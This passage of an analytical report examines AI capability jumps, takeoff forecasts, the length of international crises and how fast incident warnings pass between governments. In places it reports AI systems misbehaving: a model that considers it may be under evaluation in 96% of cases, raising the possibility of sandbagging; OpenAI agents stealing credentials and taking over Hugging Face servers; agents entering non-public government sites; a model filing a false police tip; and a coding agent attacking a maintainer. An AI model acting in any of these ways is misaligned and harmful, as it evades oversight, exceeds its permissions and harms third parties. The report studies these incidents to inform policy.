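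The break may not reflect a new source of progress. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from about March as the result of two years of research. If so, the line bent because the results of ordinary human research arrived all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the break is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text for the test.

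Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall ability, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indexes of ability show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A government that watched only one of these measures could miss a jump, or see one that made little practical difference.

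| Case | Model gains the ability | Developer notices | A government learns | The public or rivals learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | By early March 2026 | By early March 2026 | Before 7 April, exact date unknown | Late March (leak), 7 April |
| Cryptography | Unknown | In the months before December 2026 | US: probably summer. UK: by 3 December | 2–5 December 2026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | By November 2024 for the preview | By November 2024 | Unknown | 20 November 2024 (preview), 20 January 2025 |
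| Faster fall in OpenAI's loss | About February 2026 | Probably within months | Unknown | 22 November 2026 |

### Why tests miss abilities

When a capability comes to light depends on testing. A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a failure may only mean that the tester asked badly. Kojima and colleagues found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions raised a model's score on one test from 18% to 79%, with no change to the model.

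Testers may also give up too soon. If a model succeeds at an attack in 1% of its attempts, a tester who makes 50 attempts has a 61% chance of seeing no successes. A criminal needs only one success and can expect about ten from a thousand attempts.

People keep improving a model after its release by giving it better tools, such as a browser or software that lets it check its own work. Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that many such techniques helped as much as five times more training would have, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. A test that allows few tools can miss this kind of progress. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth, which showed no acceleration, gave models no outside tools and only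 five attempts to submit working code.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. These evaluations test how a model behaves rather than what it can do, so the figure doesn't show that the model hid any skills. But a model would have to recognise a test before it could deliberately underperform on it, and this one considered that possibility in nearly every case.

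Developers can miss abilities they don't think to look for. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) published the HAWK attack 16 weeks after the company announced the model that found it. A model's loss can forecast how strong it will be overall, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but it doesn't help much in predicting specific abilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. So the developer may notice an ability months after release, and an attacker may notice it first.

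### AI that improves AI

Jumps would be most dangerous if each one helped to cause the next. AI systems that did AI research could produce better systems, which would do the research faster still. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable a takeoff, and distinguishes three speeds:

- Fast: minutes, hours or days.
- Moderate: months or years.
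- Slow: decades or centuries.

The idea that AI could change everything within minutes owes a lot to Nick Bostrom, who thought a fast takeoff would leave people hardly any time to deliberate. He described the speed of takeoff as the effort that goes into improving the AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, that effort grows as the AI improves. Whether progress speeds up then depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

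Forethought, a research organisation, has tried to put numbers on this. Suppose that each doubling of all the research done so far makes AI software *r* times twofold better, so that *r* = 2 means two doublings. Suppose also that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, ten doublings take:

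| *r* | Change in time per doubling | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer each time | 4½ years |
| 1 | None | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter each time | 6 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter each time | 3 months |

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Forethought's Davidson and Houlden gave *r* a middle estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They also assumed that full automation would at first speed up software progress 2- to 32-fold. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

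The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a similar timescale in its *AI 2027* scenario the same year. It expected about a year between AI that could do all the work of the best programmers and AI far better than people at everything. It assumed that the programming AI would make research about five times as fast and that later systems would speed it up much more. Both forecasts fall in Bostrom's moderate category, since neither treats a takeoff within days as the likely case.

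The evidence from 2026 makes a feedback loop more plausible but doesn't show that it will run away. After reading METR's study of Anthropic, Davidson concluded in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI had already helped make research there about twice as fast, and that full automation was closer than he had thought. He also raised his estimate of the chance of an explosion, but by less, and he calls one "far from inevitable". Research also needs computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could still slow progress later.

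METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half after accounting for the company's growing supply of research chips. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic may have just made the same improvement a year later. If so, its acceleration could be a one-time increase, whereas a feedback loop would keep accelerating progress.

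Tadepalli uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

With the same chips, doubling the speed of progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour, and fitting a year's progress into one day would take about 46,000 times as much. The formula behind these figures is surely unreliable that far from existing data, but it gives an idea of what a fast takeoff would require. Training time is another obstacle, because the largest pretraining runs take three or four months by the outside estimates that gw cites. An AI that improved within hours would have to do it by other means, such as better tools or short rounds of further training.

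Google DeepMind's statements show how hard it is to tell whether recursive self-improvement has started. The company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal index of ability had risen steadily, and the company attributed one above-trend model to more computing power and investment in the organisation. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

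These statements conflict less than they seem to. Kavukcuoglu meant AI helping to build its successors. AI could do a large part of that work without changing the overall pace, because each further gain may take more effort. He may also have been thinking of newer models. One interview is weak evidence against a measured trend, but OpenAI also expects change soon. Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

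Slowing one part of AI development may delay dangerous capabilities only slightly. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which probably explains part of the difference. Lorica reports a related worry at Anthropic that developers required to limit pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning or find better ways to train.

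### When a jump becomes an emergency

A new ability becomes an emergency when other people could use it, copy it or come to fear it before defences adapt. The developer's lead and the defenders' speed therefore matter more than the size of the jump. With Mythos Preview, defenders had about half a year. That was long enough for a well-staffed software project such as the Linux kernel, but probably too short for a hospital running old software that nobody maintains.

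The cryptography findings might leave a narrower margin. The best open models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so if the discoveries date from summer 2026, models outside the two companies' control might be able to repeat them by summer 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI would have finished their own switch just in time, but agencies working to the 2030 deadline would be far from finished. This may be too pessimistic, because VandeHei reports that breaking encryption would take a lot of computing power, and the NCSC expects the threat to remain limited to states. On the other hand, every rival now knows from the announcement that there is something to find.

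People can panic about an AI capability even when no working attack exists. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe how, before the NSA's warning, rumours spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a famous problem with implications for encryption. The official statements that followed seemed to contradict each other, and Bitcoin's price plunged within days. A US official ended up assuring people that they didn't need to hoard food.

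A rival government might do something more dangerous than sell Bitcoin. If it believed that US companies could soon read its military messages, it would have a reason to steal the method or to act while its secrets were still safe. It couldn't easily check whether the companies had paused their work. But the US and China started talking about AI after Mythos, and a government that learns of a jump months before the public does has time to decide what to tell the other side.

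## How long international crises last

If one government came to fear an attack because of another country's AI, the two would be in an international crisis. Researchers have catalogued such crises back to 1918. Their records give some idea of how much time governments would have to settle the dispute, but not of how fast a worm or a group of rogue agents would spread.

### How researchers define a crisis

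The standard catalogue of international crises is the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) dataset. The political scientists Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld founded the project, which began in 1975 according to *A Century of International Crisis Behavior* (Wilkenfeld, Beardsley and James, 2026). The latest release, *Version 16*, covers 512 crises between 1918 and 2021, or about five a year.

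In the project's codebook, Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, count a state as being in crisis when its top leaders perceive all of these:

- a threat to basic values, which can mean anything from influence abroad to the country's survival
- limited time to respond
- a high probability of military hostilities

An international crisis also requires two or more adversaries whose dealings have become more hostile in a way that challenges the existing regional or global order.

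A crisis begins for a state with a trigger, the event that first makes its leaders feel danger and time pressure, such as a speech, an embargo, a coup or an attack. Researchers look for the trigger's date in leaders' diaries, memoirs and speeches. The crisis ends for that state when its leaders feel the danger and time pressure falling back towards normal. The crisis as a whole runs from the first state's trigger to the last state's exit. If one country is in crisis from 1 to 20 March and its rival from 10 to 30 March, the whole crisis lasts 30 days, although neither country was in it for more than 21.

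These dates depend on what leaders believed. Soviet missiles began to arrive in Cuba in September 1962, but the American crisis started on 16 October, when President Kennedy learned of them. Sometimes only one side believes there is a crisis. Hewitt and Wilkenfeld found 109 such crises between 1918 and 1994, according to the project's release page. This could easily happen in an AI emergency. If runaway agents attacked one country's hospitals, the government of the country they came from might see only a company's technical problem.

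### Why the average is misleading

Neither the codebook's entry on duration nor the release page gives the mean or median duration, or the share of crises that ended within a day, a week, a month or a year. Researchers have to calculate these figures from the data files. The individual cases in this table show how widely durations vary. The two conflicts from 2025 are too recent for the dataset, so their dates are those of the main events.

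| Crisis | Start | End | Length, counting both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| German takeover of Czechoslovakia | 14 March 1939 | 15 March 1939 | 2 days |
| Israel and Iran | 13 June 2025 | 24 June 2025 | 12 days |
| India and Pakistan | 22 April 2025 | 10 May 2025 | 19 days |
| Cuban missile crisis | 16 October 1962 | 20 November 1962 | 36 days |
| Assassination of King Alexander of Yugoslavia | 9 October 1934 | 10 December 1934 | 63 days |
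| Israel's mobilisation against Egypt | 10 April 1973 | Late June 1973 | About 11 weeks |
| Berlin blockade | 7 June 1948 | 12 May 1949 | 340 days |

These seven crises are not a random sample, but they show how much one long crisis can raise an average. Their mean length is about 79 days, while the median is 36. Without the Berlin blockade, the mean would drop to 35 days and the median only to about 28. Long crises also raise the mean in larger collections, because a crisis can't last less than zero days but can last for years, as one between Mauritania and Senegal did from 1989 to 1991. Only the Berlin blockade lasted more than 11 weeks, roughly the mean for these seven, so a mediator who took that long to get started would have missed the other six.

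Wars can last even longer. freerangestats.info's *Durations of wars* (2026), a blogger's analysis of historical data, finds that modern wars last more than a year on average, though a few very long ones raise that average considerably. It estimates that a war that has already lasted 74 days will last a median of 261 days in total, or about six months more, with an 80% chance of ending between day 95 and day 1,752.

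A crisis's measured length also depends on where researchers divide one crisis from the next. Israel's 1973 mobilisation crisis subsided in June, but Egypt and Syria attacked Israel that October. A government that relaxed in June would have badly misjudged the danger.

### What goes with longer and shorter crises

In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) studied how soon crises tend to end after different kinds of actions. They divided the ICB project's written accounts of 475 crises into steps, each a sentence reporting an action or statement, and trained a statistical model to predict how many steps remained. The model predicted a longer crisis when states had recently formed a military alliance, issued an ultimatum, broken off negotiations or declared war. It predicted an earlier end after a retreat, a surrender, mediation or an unconditional offer.

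More surprisingly, crises also tended to end soon after heavy fighting. This fits the theory that states fight partly because they disagree about who would win, since a decisive battle reduces that disagreement. A new alliance has the opposite effect because it makes the outcome harder to predict.

The number of steps in an account is a poor measure of how many days a crisis lasted, because a frantic week may take twenty sentences to describe and a quiet year only one. The accounts also tend to describe mediation near the end, which could make it look more effective than it was. States may also accept a mediator only once they have decided to stop. Douglass and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, so their results don't show that sending a mediator shortens a crisis.

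Crises also last longer when states form military coalitions, by about 284 days on one estimate for the period since the Second World War. The estimate accounts for the possibility that states form coalitions when they already expect a long crisis. Allies have to agree with each other as well as with the enemy, which would slow any settlement.

Nuclear weapons can shorten a crisis. *Winning with the Bomb* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) found that between 1945 and 2000, crises between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state tended to be much shorter than crises between two non-nuclear states. The nuclear state was also more likely to prevail, so some of these crises may have been short because the weaker side gave in. Czechoslovakia gave in even faster, without any nuclear threat. In the middle of the night, Hitler gave President Emil Hácha a choice between surrender and invasion, and Hácha signed before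 dawn.

A short crisis can be a diplomatic failure, and a peacekeeping force may make a crisis longer by preventing a quick conquest. *UN intervention and the duration of international crises* (Beardsley, 2012) therefore analyses compromise, victory and stalemate separately instead of treating every early end as a success. Beardsley's book *The Mediation Dilemma* examines why mediation tends to calm conflicts in the short run but leaves settlements that are more fragile later.

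### How long leaders had in the Cuban missile crisis

A crisis can last much longer than the time leaders have to make the most important decisions. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) studied the first three moves in 300 crises: the trigger, the other side's response and the challenger's reply. They report some evidence that this early phase is the most volatile, because neither side yet knows the other's red lines or how the other will interpret its actions.

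Kennedy had an unusual amount of time to choose his first response. He kept the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba secret for six days while his advisers argued, and many of them at first favoured an air strike. By 21 October he had settled on a naval blockade, which he announced the next evening. If the Soviet government had revealed on 16 October that it knew of the discovery, he might have had to choose while an air strike was still the leading option.

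The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then had six days to respond, but the pressure rose sharply at the end. On 27 October, a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. That evening, the president's brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the United States needed an answer the next day. The following morning, Khrushchev announced over the radio that he would withdraw the missiles. He used the radio because diplomatic messages were taking hours to arrive. These delays led the two countries to set up a hotline in 1963.

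At least one decision was faster still. Also on 27 October, US warships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him out of it. The officers may have had only minutes to decide, and neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew about the argument.

During the remaining 23 days of the crisis, the Soviet Union removed the missiles and bargained with the United States over Soviet bombers in Cuba. Nearly two thirds of the crisis's official length came after the most important decision. Someone who knew only that the crisis lasted 36 days would greatly overestimate how long diplomats had to prevent a war.

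Even detailed records of past crises can be a poor guide at the turning point. In the model of Douglass and colleagues, a series of events had pointed to an early end to the Cuban missile crisis. The loss of a spy plane raised the predicted length again, but Khrushchev backed down the next day.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of involvement, which Pakistan denied. India waited 15 days before striking targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir in the early hours of 7 May. The two nuclear-armed countries then fought with aircraft, missiles and drones for about 88 hours.

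On 8 May, Vice President JD Vance said that the United States would not get involved in a war that was none of its business. The next day he phoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to encourage talks, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted officials in India and Pakistan. On 10 May, a senior Pakistani officer phoned his Indian counterpart at 15:35 Indian time, and they agreed that both sides would stop firing at 17:00. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire held.

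Pakistan thanked President Trump for bringing about the ceasefire, but India says the two armies arranged it themselves. Both accounts may be partly true, since American pressure could have prompted a call that the two officers then handled alone. The final agreement took at most 85 minutes to reach and put into effect. The officers could act quickly because they already had a way to talk and needed to agree only on when to stop. Questions about Kashmir and the countries' shared rivers remained unresolved.

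Foreign governments had 15 days between the killings in Kashmir and the first Indian strike to try to prevent the fighting, then less than four days to stop it. A process that needed a week would have been useful if it began right after the killings, but the fighting would have ended before the process did if it began with the first strike.

### Israel and Iran, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military leaders on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman. Iran fired missiles at Israel that evening and cancelled the meeting. European foreign ministers met their Iranian counterpart in Geneva on 20 June but failed to stop the war.

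The United States joined on 22 June by bombing three nuclear sites. Iran responded the next day by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, and its advance warning helped keep casualties down. Trump announced a ceasefire within hours, and Qatar helped persuade Iran to accept it. The fighting stopped on 24 June, after each side had accused the other of breaking the ceasefire.

Douglass and colleagues found that crises usually last longer when a third country enters the war, but this war ended two days after the American attack. That may be because the attack damaged the sites that Israel could not destroy alone, and Iran had reason to avoid a longer war with the United States. Trump was both a peacemaker and a negotiator for one of the combatants, so the case shows little about what a neutral mediator could have done in the same time.

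The peace lasted about eight months before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and freerangestats.info published its estimates on the 74th day of that war. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022, was in its fourth year when the two short conflicts of 2025 took place, so they don't show that crises in general are getting shorter.

### What carries over to AI emergencies

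The length of past crises is no evidence about how long an emergency caused by a computer worm or runaway AI agents would last. The states in the ICB dataset could bargain, because they had leaders who could make an offer, order a retreat or accept a mediator, and such actions are among those that tend to precede a quick end. Nobody can agree to halt a worm unless its maker kept a way to stop it. Runaway agents might respond to messages, as Anthropic's quarrelling agents did to each other, but a government couldn't assume that a promise from one agent would bind the rest.

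The dataset also probably misses some of the fastest dangers. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged within minutes that the alarm was false. The false alarm could have led to nuclear war, but it wouldn't fit the ICB definition because the country's top leaders had no chance to perceive a threat before the event was over. Events that end this quickly also leave fewer speeches and diary entries for researchers to find.

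*Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) fills part of the gap with a dataset of events that fall just short of the definition of a crisis. These confrontations are less intense, but not necessarily faster. Very slow dangers are also missing, because the definition requires leaders to feel that their time is limited. If AI gradually weakened a country's institutions over ten years, there might never be an event that triggered a crisis.

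The records are much more useful for disputes between governments that an AI emergency might cause. Suppose an American company's AI agents shut down a Chinese port within ten minutes. The company might stop them the same day, but Chinese leaders would still have to decide whether the attack was deliberate and how to respond. The dispute would then be between two governments that could bargain, and it could easily last weeks, even if automated forces fought the first clash within minutes.

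A government might have to decide whether to retaliate before it has evidence about the cause. In the Hugging Face incident, attribution took four days after the victim went public, even though both companies were American and wanted to solve the problem. If the Chinese government waited 15 days, as India did after the killings in Kashmir, it would probably know by then whose agents were responsible, though not necessarily whether anyone had ordered the attack. If it retaliated on the first day, as Iran did in June 2025, it would have to guess who was responsible.

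A quarrel between two governments would do the most damage if the AI emergency were still growing and they needed to cooperate against it. Suppose they blamed each other for an engineered virus and refused to share samples for 19 days, the length of the India–Pakistan crisis. An outbreak that doubled every 3.8 days would grow 32-fold in that time. Even if it doubled only every 8.5 days, it would grow almost fivefold.

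## How quickly warnings reach other governments

Two governments can cooperate against a virus or a group of runaway AI agents only once both know about the threat. In most AI emergencies, a company would be the first to know. It would have to recognise the event and tell its government, which would decide whether to warn anyone abroad. A message takes seconds to send, so nearly all the delay comes before anyone sends it or after it arrives.

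### Hotlines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in 1998 on a secure telephone link between their presidents, and in 2008 on the Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. They added a hotline for cybercrime in 2016. According to Karson and Koh, a caller must give 48 hours' notice to use the defence link. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours, well within that notice period, to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to wide control.

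China has often declined to talk during a crisis, as Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, describe:

| Event | American attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | President Clinton calls President Jiang | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
| Collision of a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter, 2001 | The US ambassador calls the foreign ministry | The ministry answers after 12 hours |
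| Chinese fears of a US attack before the election, 2020 | General Milley calls his counterpart | The call goes through and reassures China |
| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | Milley and the defence secretary try to reach their counterparts | Neither gets through |
| US shooting down of a Chinese balloon, 2023 | The defence secretary asks for a call on the defence link | China refuses |

Karson and Koh say that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered in 1999 and 2001. This is consistent with the 12-hour wait in 2001, because the ambassador was using a different channel.

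Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for the silence. Chinese leaders tend to think hotlines encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast. They may also hope to gain something from a crisis by leaving the other side uncertain. Chinese officials also don't want to talk to Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days or longer. This delay would occur even in an emergency where China wanted help, and a better phone line would not prevent it.

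A government might be more willing to acknowledge a warning sent by text. Freeman and McFarland describe a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text-only hotline on which a junior official could confirm receipt without committing the government to anything. The first hotline between Washington and Moscow also carried text, and the two governments used it dozens of times. But a government that confirms receipt may still not act on the message. In 2016, the crew of a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged the radio messages asking for it back, and then ignored them.

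Most of the failures in the table followed American actions that angered China. In 2020, by contrast, China feared an attack and wanted to know what the United States intended. It would probably also answer a warning about a computer worm spreading through its own hospitals, but it would be less likely to answer if it thought the worm was an American weapon.

### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

The Soviet Union did not tell other countries about the Chernobyl nuclear disaster for nearly three days. The reactor exploded at 01:23 Moscow time on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power plant about 1,100 kilometres away, and Swedish diplomats began asking Soviet officials whether there had been an accident. Moscow announced one at about 21:00 that day, almost 68 hours after the explosion. Other governments could have used those hours to keep contaminated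 milk away from children.

On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which came into force a month later. It requires a government to notify "forthwith" any country that a release of radioactive material could endanger. The convention sets no deadline in hours, but the duty begins as soon as a dangerous release across a border is likely, even if no one abroad has fallen ill.

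The International Health Regulations, which govern outbreaks of disease, give a government 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 to notify WHO if the event might be an international emergency. Governments must report even a single case of a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. They don't always comply, and WHO has no power to punish them for answering late. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The regulations require an initial reply within 24 hours, but Chinese officials replied on 3 January.

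Sweden could detect Chernobyl's fallout with its own instruments, but no foreign government has an instrument that detects a theft of model weights or a runaway test inside an AI company. Other governments will therefore rely even more on a warning from the country where an AI emergency starts.

### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Laws on AI incidents mainly oblige companies to tell regulators:

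| Rule | Who tells whom | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Company to national regulator | The company becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Developer to the state's emergency office | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
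| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer to the state | The developer learns of an incident or has good reason to believe one happened | 72 hours |
| International Health Regulations | Government to WHO | An urgent report reaches the national authorities | 48 hours to assess it, then 24 to notify |
| Nuclear notification convention | Government to the countries at risk | An accident that could endanger another country | "Forthwith" |

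Only the last two rules cover warnings between governments worldwide. Among the AI laws, the EU's comes closest, because it requires national regulators to notify the European Commission of serious incidents. California and New York require no notice to foreign governments.

The delays can add up. Suppose a Californian developer took its full 15 days to report an incident and the US government then gave 48 hours' notice for a call on the defence link. China would hear of the incident 17 days after the developer discovered it. By then, a harm that doubled every five days would have grown more than tenfold.

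The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. OpenAI's staff saw agents using an improvised message board in late May 2026, but the company did not recognise its part in the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. A 15-day deadline counted from the first sighting would have expired in mid-June, about a month before the attack. If counted from 20 July, it would have expired on 4 August. Even a one-hour deadline starting on 20 July would not have helped, because the theft was already over.

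### Rules that wait for harm

An event also has to count as an incident before any deadline applies. Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on AI laws and on rules from fields such as health and finance. They then checked ten documented incidents by hand to find which criterion would have triggered an alert and on what evidence. They also changed details of each case, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer changed.

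Five of the ten incidents called for international coordination:

- the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025
- a flood of sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok
- psychological harm to chatbot users
- two Russian influence operations, one of them the Pravda network

Two other cases warranted an alert to other governments. In one, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 1.5 million login tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The remaining three cases did not meet the criteria: military targeting, an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed use of AI, and a school shooting.

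The most important finding for the speed of warnings is that existing laws often require harm to have occurred before an incident must be reported. This is true of almost all of the EU AI Act's categories of serious incident and of California's rule on stolen weights. A developer can see the theft but may never hear of the harm, so the 15-day reporting period might never start. According to Gomez and colleagues, California requires a report without confirmed harm only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

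They propose that weight theft, loss of the developer's control, and AI assistance with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons should each trigger an immediate warning, as a single case of smallpox does. Their argument applies when there is little time to intervene, severe and permanent harm is likely without intervention, and no single party can see both the cause and the harm. A hostile state's theft of frontier weights fits this description well. There are few frontier developers, so confirmed thefts would not produce an overwhelming number of reports.

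None of the ten incidents involved stolen weights, so this finding comes from a reading of the laws rather than from the test. The gap is also smaller in Europe than it would be under the Act alone, because developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen weights, within five days.

Laws that judge each incident separately can miss harm spread across many small incidents. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, few of which would have counted as a severe incident alone. EU rules require financial firms to combine incidents that share a cause, and a similar rule could apply to AI companies. When criminals attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, a regulator with all the reports would have recognized a campaign, even though each victim might have seen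 only one minor break-in.

The same researchers wrote and applied the criteria, and others might have classified some cases differently. The criteria also exclude the school shooting because AI did not cause it, even though a warning might have saved lives. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with the attacker, but the company allegedly didn't alert the authorities.

### Two delays in 2026

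In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website, during training and testing inside the company. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The delay was therefore two to four months. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI said it had no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

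In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic published the case on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

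California's law probably wouldn't have required a report of either event, since nobody was hurt. Part of each delay was probably the time before the company noticed what its model had done, which no reporting deadline can shorten. Once a company knows, it can act quickly. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day it found the stolen credentials in its agents' files.

Companies may also act faster when the damage is serious. But a developer can't always judge the damage alone. The police could have told Anthropic within a day whether a detective had acted on the tip, but only if Anthropic had asked.

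### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In May 2026, after President Trump's visit to Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two countries would start a dialogue on AI. By then, Anthropic's Mythos model had raised concern about AI in both countries, according to Karson and Koh. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected talks on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors within four to eight weeks.

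The incident channel took until September:

- 20 September: US and Chinese economic officials discuss a communication channel for AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026).
- 24 September: China's commerce ministry says that the two sides have held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks in the United States, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.
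- 25 September: Trump and President Xi finish a two-day summit in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that it ended without a formal AI agreement. Hours later, the White House announces that the two countries will set up a channel for incidents.

The United States and China agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes nearly identical descriptions of the deal from both governments. They agreed to hold another exchange by November in the American version, or in November in the Chinese one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

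China and the United States left the details of reporting for later. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, quotes people involved on the Chinese side as saying that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. These included which events to report, how soon, what information to share, and what should happen if a government failed to report. The two countries also needed to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.

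On 10 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes found that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert. The two governments hadn't announced a date for the November exchange either.

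After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That promise is about weapons and does not speed up warnings. On the day of the meeting, Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

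It's unclear whether the separate November exchange took place. On 24 November, a Caixin commentary on what the dialogue should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. Neither government is known to have announced it since. Officials may have met quietly, or the Shenzhen summit may have replaced the exchange.

As of 5 December, ten weeks after the agreement, no triggers, staffing plan or response times are publicly known. The channel could still carry a first warning if officials on each side have a number to call. But they might disagree about whether an event was serious enough to call about, and the person who answered might not understand it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

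### Would Beijing answer?

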